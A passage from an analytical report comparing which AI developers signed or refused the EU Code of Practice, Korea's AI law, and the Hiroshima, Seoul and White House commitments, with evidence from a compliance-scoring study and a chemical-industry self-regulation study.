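OpenAI probably knew the rule applied to it, because Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) had named OpenAI and Google in January as companies that met the criteria. The weak incentive was deliberate. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’* reports that the ministry said it had kept duties and sanctions to a minimum.

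### Six explanations and the cases against them

The burden a regime places on a company is hard to observe, so most explanations of who signed rely on some visible feature of the company or the regime. Each of the six explanations below fits at least one case, but not all of them.

| Explanation | A case that supports it | A case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Legal exposure | Seven developers signed the EU Code, which has a law with large fines behind it; only Anthropic had finished its notice in Korea, where fines are tiny | Meta refused the Code although it could be fined billions for breaching the Act |
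| Fit with existing practice | Anthropic signed a Code that it said built on its own Responsible Scaling Policy | Meta updated its Frontier AI Framework four days before it refused |
| Copyright risk | xAI called the copyright provisions an "over-reach" and left that chapter unsigned | OpenAI signed the chapter while rights holders were suing it |
| Open-weight release | Meta published the weights of its Llama models and refused | Mistral publishes weights and signed everything |
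| Political backing | The US administration criticised the Code, and xAI signed only one chapter | Microsoft signed the whole Code despite the criticism |
| Eligibility | DeepSeek could not file a Hiroshima report because of where it is based | Meta could have filed in both rounds and didn't |

Eligibility is the only one of the six that can settle a case without further evidence. For example, DeepSeek's absence from the OECD's list isn't evidence of its attitude to reporting. The same is true of the absence of safety results in Korea, where the government said in January that no model met the conditions. But eligibility explains only why some companies are missing. It can't explain any difference among the seven American developers under the Code, which was open to all of them.

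Legal exposure explains acceptance reasonably well across regimes but poorly within the EU. All nine developers faced the same Act, so the Act by itself can't explain why seven signed the Code of Practice and two didn't. It also can't explain why five developers filed Hiroshima reports in 2025, when no law required them to.

Comparing pairs of companies is more informative than looking for one cause that explains every company's decision. Meta and Mistral both release models openly, but only Meta refused the EU Code, so open release isn't enough to produce a refusal. Hostility to EU regulation isn't enough either, since Meta and xAI both objected to overreach and xAI still accepted the safety chapter.

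Amazon submitted a Hiroshima report in 2025 but has not yet submitted one for 2026. Neither its copyright risks nor its eligibility changed in a way that would explain the difference, and the report may just be late. Some other blanks in the table may have equally ordinary causes.

Only two of the nine companies, Meta and xAI, did not sign the full EU code, and six explanations can be combined in dozens of ways to fit two cases. An account that combines copyright, open weights and politics may explain both companies perfectly only because there are so few cases to fit.

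### Whether partial signature is a weakness

Letting companies sign individual chapters is arguably a weakness, because a company can claim credit for supporting safety while avoiding commitments on training data and copyright, where outsiders such as publishers have the most direct interest. The AI Office then has to assess that company by two methods at once, and a reader of the list of signatories may not notice that the company signed only one of the three chapters. If several large developers followed xAI's example, the Code would stop being a common standard.

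The opposite view is that signing only part of the Code suggests a company has read what it signs. If signatures were only a gesture, xAI could have signed all three chapters for goodwill or none in protest. Instead it signed the safety chapter, which requires the most work from a frontier developer, and rejected the other two. The European Commission describes the chapters as "separately authored", and they correspond to separate duties, so accepting one without the others is at least coherent. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the AI Office might have lost xAI's safety commitments without gaining its copyright ones.

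The chapters may also differ in how far they go beyond the law. According to Digital Watch, lawyers at William Fry considered the copyright section stricter, though they thought it lacked safeguards against the misuse of data obtained from third parties. A company could therefore accept the safety chapter as a fair account of its duties while sincerely believing that the copyright chapter adds to them.

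xAI's choice is good evidence that it saw a difference between the chapters, but the rest of the list weakens the claim that companies in general weighed them one by one. Many of the 21 full signatories signed the safety chapter even though they have no systemic-risk model. The option to choose seems to have mattered little to signatories other than xAI.

On balance, the option to sign only part of the code looks like a modest strength. The AI Office loses some uniformity, but the Act's transparency and copyright duties still bind xAI, and the office has specific safety commitments to check. That judgement would change if xAI failed to keep those commitments, because it would have received credit for signing without doing what it promised.

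### Seoul and the White House: promises with no law behind them

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, Meta and xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges with no law behind them. The main pledge is that each company will write and publish its own framework for managing the most serious risks.

Meta had also joined the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023, so it has signed two sets of safety pledges that no regulator enforced and refused the EU code, which is tied to a law. This suggests that Meta objects more to detailed terms and a regulator who checks them than to having a safety framework. xAI accepted such checks for safety, so the two companies' signatures in Seoul did not predict how they would respond to the EU code a year later.

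The frameworks that now exist are difficult to credit to the Seoul commitments. Anthropic's policy is older than the summit. The dated version of xAI's framework came out three weeks after the company agreed to sign the EU's safety chapter, so the Seoul commitments, the EU chapter or neither could have prompted it.

The best evidence on whether companies keep such promises concerns the White House commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, using evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores and settled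 the rest by discussing them with their co-authors.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, Cohere about 43% and Apple 13.3%. xAI and Mistral had not signed these commitments and were not in the sample.

Meta, which later refused to sign the Code, tied with one full signatory and scored well above another. Refusing to join one regime therefore does not reliably predict how much a company discloses under another.

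Scores varied even more between commitments. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and their company scores fit the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with governments. The average for watermarking and tracing AI-generated content was 92.2%, largely because many of the companies made no audio or image models, so they received full marks for a commitment that required nothing of them.

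These scores measure published evidence. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish what they did, and some had good reasons to keep security details private. A low score can therefore mean that a company did little or that it did not disclose what it did. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

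The study also cannot show that the commitments caused the good scores, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that didn't sign. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups signed more than 15 months before the scoring, so the researchers suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments when they signed. They recommend that companies say whether they changed anything because of a promise. This information is also missing for the Code.

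Wang and colleagues describe one earlier assessment, a 2024 article in *MIT Technology Review*. Its reporter asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six answered. The article found more progress on adversarial testing and watermarking than on sharing information and public reporting. It relied on the companies' brief answers, but its findings largely agree with the later scores.

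### What chemical companies did after they signed

A study of the American chemical industry does have a comparison group. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, examines Responsible Care, a programme that the industry's trade association created in 1989 to restore public confidence after accidents such as the one at Bhopal. Members accepted six codes with over 100 management practices. They set their own targets and assessed their own progress each year. No outsider had to verify the results, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

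The researchers used an official inventory of toxic releases covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared every plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Plants above a certain size had to report their releases even if their owners had not joined the programme, so the researchers could compare members with non-members and look at the years before the programme began.

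Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, as were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business. In one statistical model, members improved more slowly than non-members. In a second model, which controls for fixed differences between companies, the programme had no significant effect, but that model could detect an effect only in the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that membership did harm and more confident that it didn't speed up improvement.

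Data on members alone would have suggested the opposite. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully report large reductions. But non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace.

The result has weaknesses. Members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully, and the models account for only a small part of the variation in improvement. The result also comes from only one programme in one industry.

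Hiroshima reporting is the closest to Responsible Care, because both rely on companies' unverified accounts of themselves. The EU Code differs in having outside enforcement, which King and Lenox thought mattered most. They suggested that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", and pointed to a more successful safety programme in the nuclear industry, which had a government regulator behind it. King later added impartial checks on compliance and a forum for revising the rules, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. The Code has a regulator that can impose fines, a commitment to outside evaluation and a taskforce of signatories. It is less certain that the AI Office is well enough informed, because it has a small safety staff and relies on what companies send it.

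AI regulators have nothing like the inventory of toxic releases. Every provider must produce a training-data summary, but these summaries measure disclosure, and a company can write an excellent one for a dangerous model. Serious-incident reports would be closer, since the Act requires them from every provider of a systemic-risk model, whether or not it signed the Code. If the AI Office published yearly counts for each developer, outsiders could at least compare Meta with the seven full signatories. They would have to be careful, because a company that monitors its models well will find and report more incidents than one that doesn't.

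New laws elsewhere will make any change in developers' behavior harder to attribute to one regime. New York has begun registering companies for a law that will require them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and Australia plans to make independent evaluation and incident reporting mandatory, according to Kim Dong-won. If OpenAI reports incidents faster in 2027, the EU Code will be only one of several possible reasons.
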